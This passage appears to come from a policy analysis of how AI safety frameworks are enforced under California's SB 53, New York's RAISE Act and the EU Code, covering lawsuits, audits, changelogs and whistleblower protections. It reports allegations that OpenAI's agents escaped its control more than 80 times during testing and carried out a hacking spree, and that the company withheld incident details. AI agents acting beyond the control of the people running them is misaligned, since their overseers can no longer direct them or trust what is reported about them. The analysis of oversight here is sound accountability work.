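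California has gone further with OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued in mid-November. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53. But an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute, so SB 53 could still matter in the case.

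The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents might well have given a signatory of the EU Code reason to check whether its released models behaved similarly. But the public learned the figure from a lawsuit, months after the Office of Emergency Services decided that the best-known incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

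California says it could not get a full account from OpenAI even with a subpoena. It accuses OpenAI of withholding details of incidents the company knew about and of supplying "just a smattering of publicly available information" with redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). A court has not tested these allegations. If they are true, a prosecutor trying to prove a missed reassessment would face the same obstacle, because the case would need a list of incidents.

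Four advocacy groups filed a separate suit in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order, not penalties. The distinction could matter under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek penalties but the law's penalty section does not mention injunctions. If courts allowed private groups to enforce frameworks this way, many more people would have a reason to look for missed reassessments. The companies would probably argue that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the state.

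New York has had nothing to enforce yet, because the RAISE Act is not in force.

### Audits, changelogs and whistleblowers

Outside audits would address the problem most directly. An auditor could compare the triggers in a company's framework with its records of jailbreaks, incidents and model changes, and check whether each required reassessment happened on time. This should cost much less than a reassessment because the auditor would not have to retest the model.

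California considered independent third-party audits. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) includes a section on them in its outline of the bill, but the section with that number in the enacted law requires a yearly study of definitions.

Cost is a weak objection to audits for companies with revenue above $500 million, though a thorough audit would also take up safety staff's time. Confidentiality is a more serious concern, because an auditor would see working jailbreaks and details of the company's security, and a leak could help attackers. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping the records on their own premises, and METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can examine private data and publish a redacted report.

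An audit also has limits that no security arrangement can fix. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework would pass a company whose framework contained no triggers for reassessment.

Neither California nor New York requires a company to keep earlier versions of its framework online or publish a changelog. A company could do both in a few hours, and the existing rules on redaction would cover anything sensitive. A changelog would help the state establish which promise applied on a given day, but it would not show whether the event that triggers a reassessment had happened.

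To make missed reassessments easier to detect, a company could keep a log of every event it considered as a possible trigger, with the date, the decision and the reasons. The regulator could see the full log, and the public could see only the number of entries. Lawyers might advise staff to write less down, since each entry could become evidence. Companies with the most events to record would probably keep the shortest logs if logging were voluntary, so a rule would have to require the log and penalise serious omissions.

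Employees may be the only people who know that a reassessment is overdue. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a developer in California may not prevent covered employees from disclosing information if the employees have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities endanger the public or that it has violated SB 53. If the developer committed to a reassessment in its framework, missing it would be such a violation. Otherwise, the employee would have to rely on the danger to the public, which is harder to judge.

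The whistleblower protections cover only some workers. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) describes yearly notices of rights for employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and monthly updates to a whistleblower on the company's investigation. Late amendments removed contractors from the protections, according to the California State Assembly analysis. This leaves a gap if a company uses contractors to test its safeguards or review abusive accounts, because they may be the first to see a filter fail.

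The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provision, but it leaves protections in other laws intact. Mätzler reports that the EU's AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. Those businesses may notice a changed model or a weakened filter before the regulator does.

Companies can reasonably worry that an employee will disclose trade secrets or mistake a careful decision not to reassess for a violation. A confidential channel to the regulator reduces both risks, since the regulator can ask for the company's reasons before anything becomes public. But the staff who see jailbreaks and misuse can report a missed reassessment only if they also know what the company committed to do about them in its framework.
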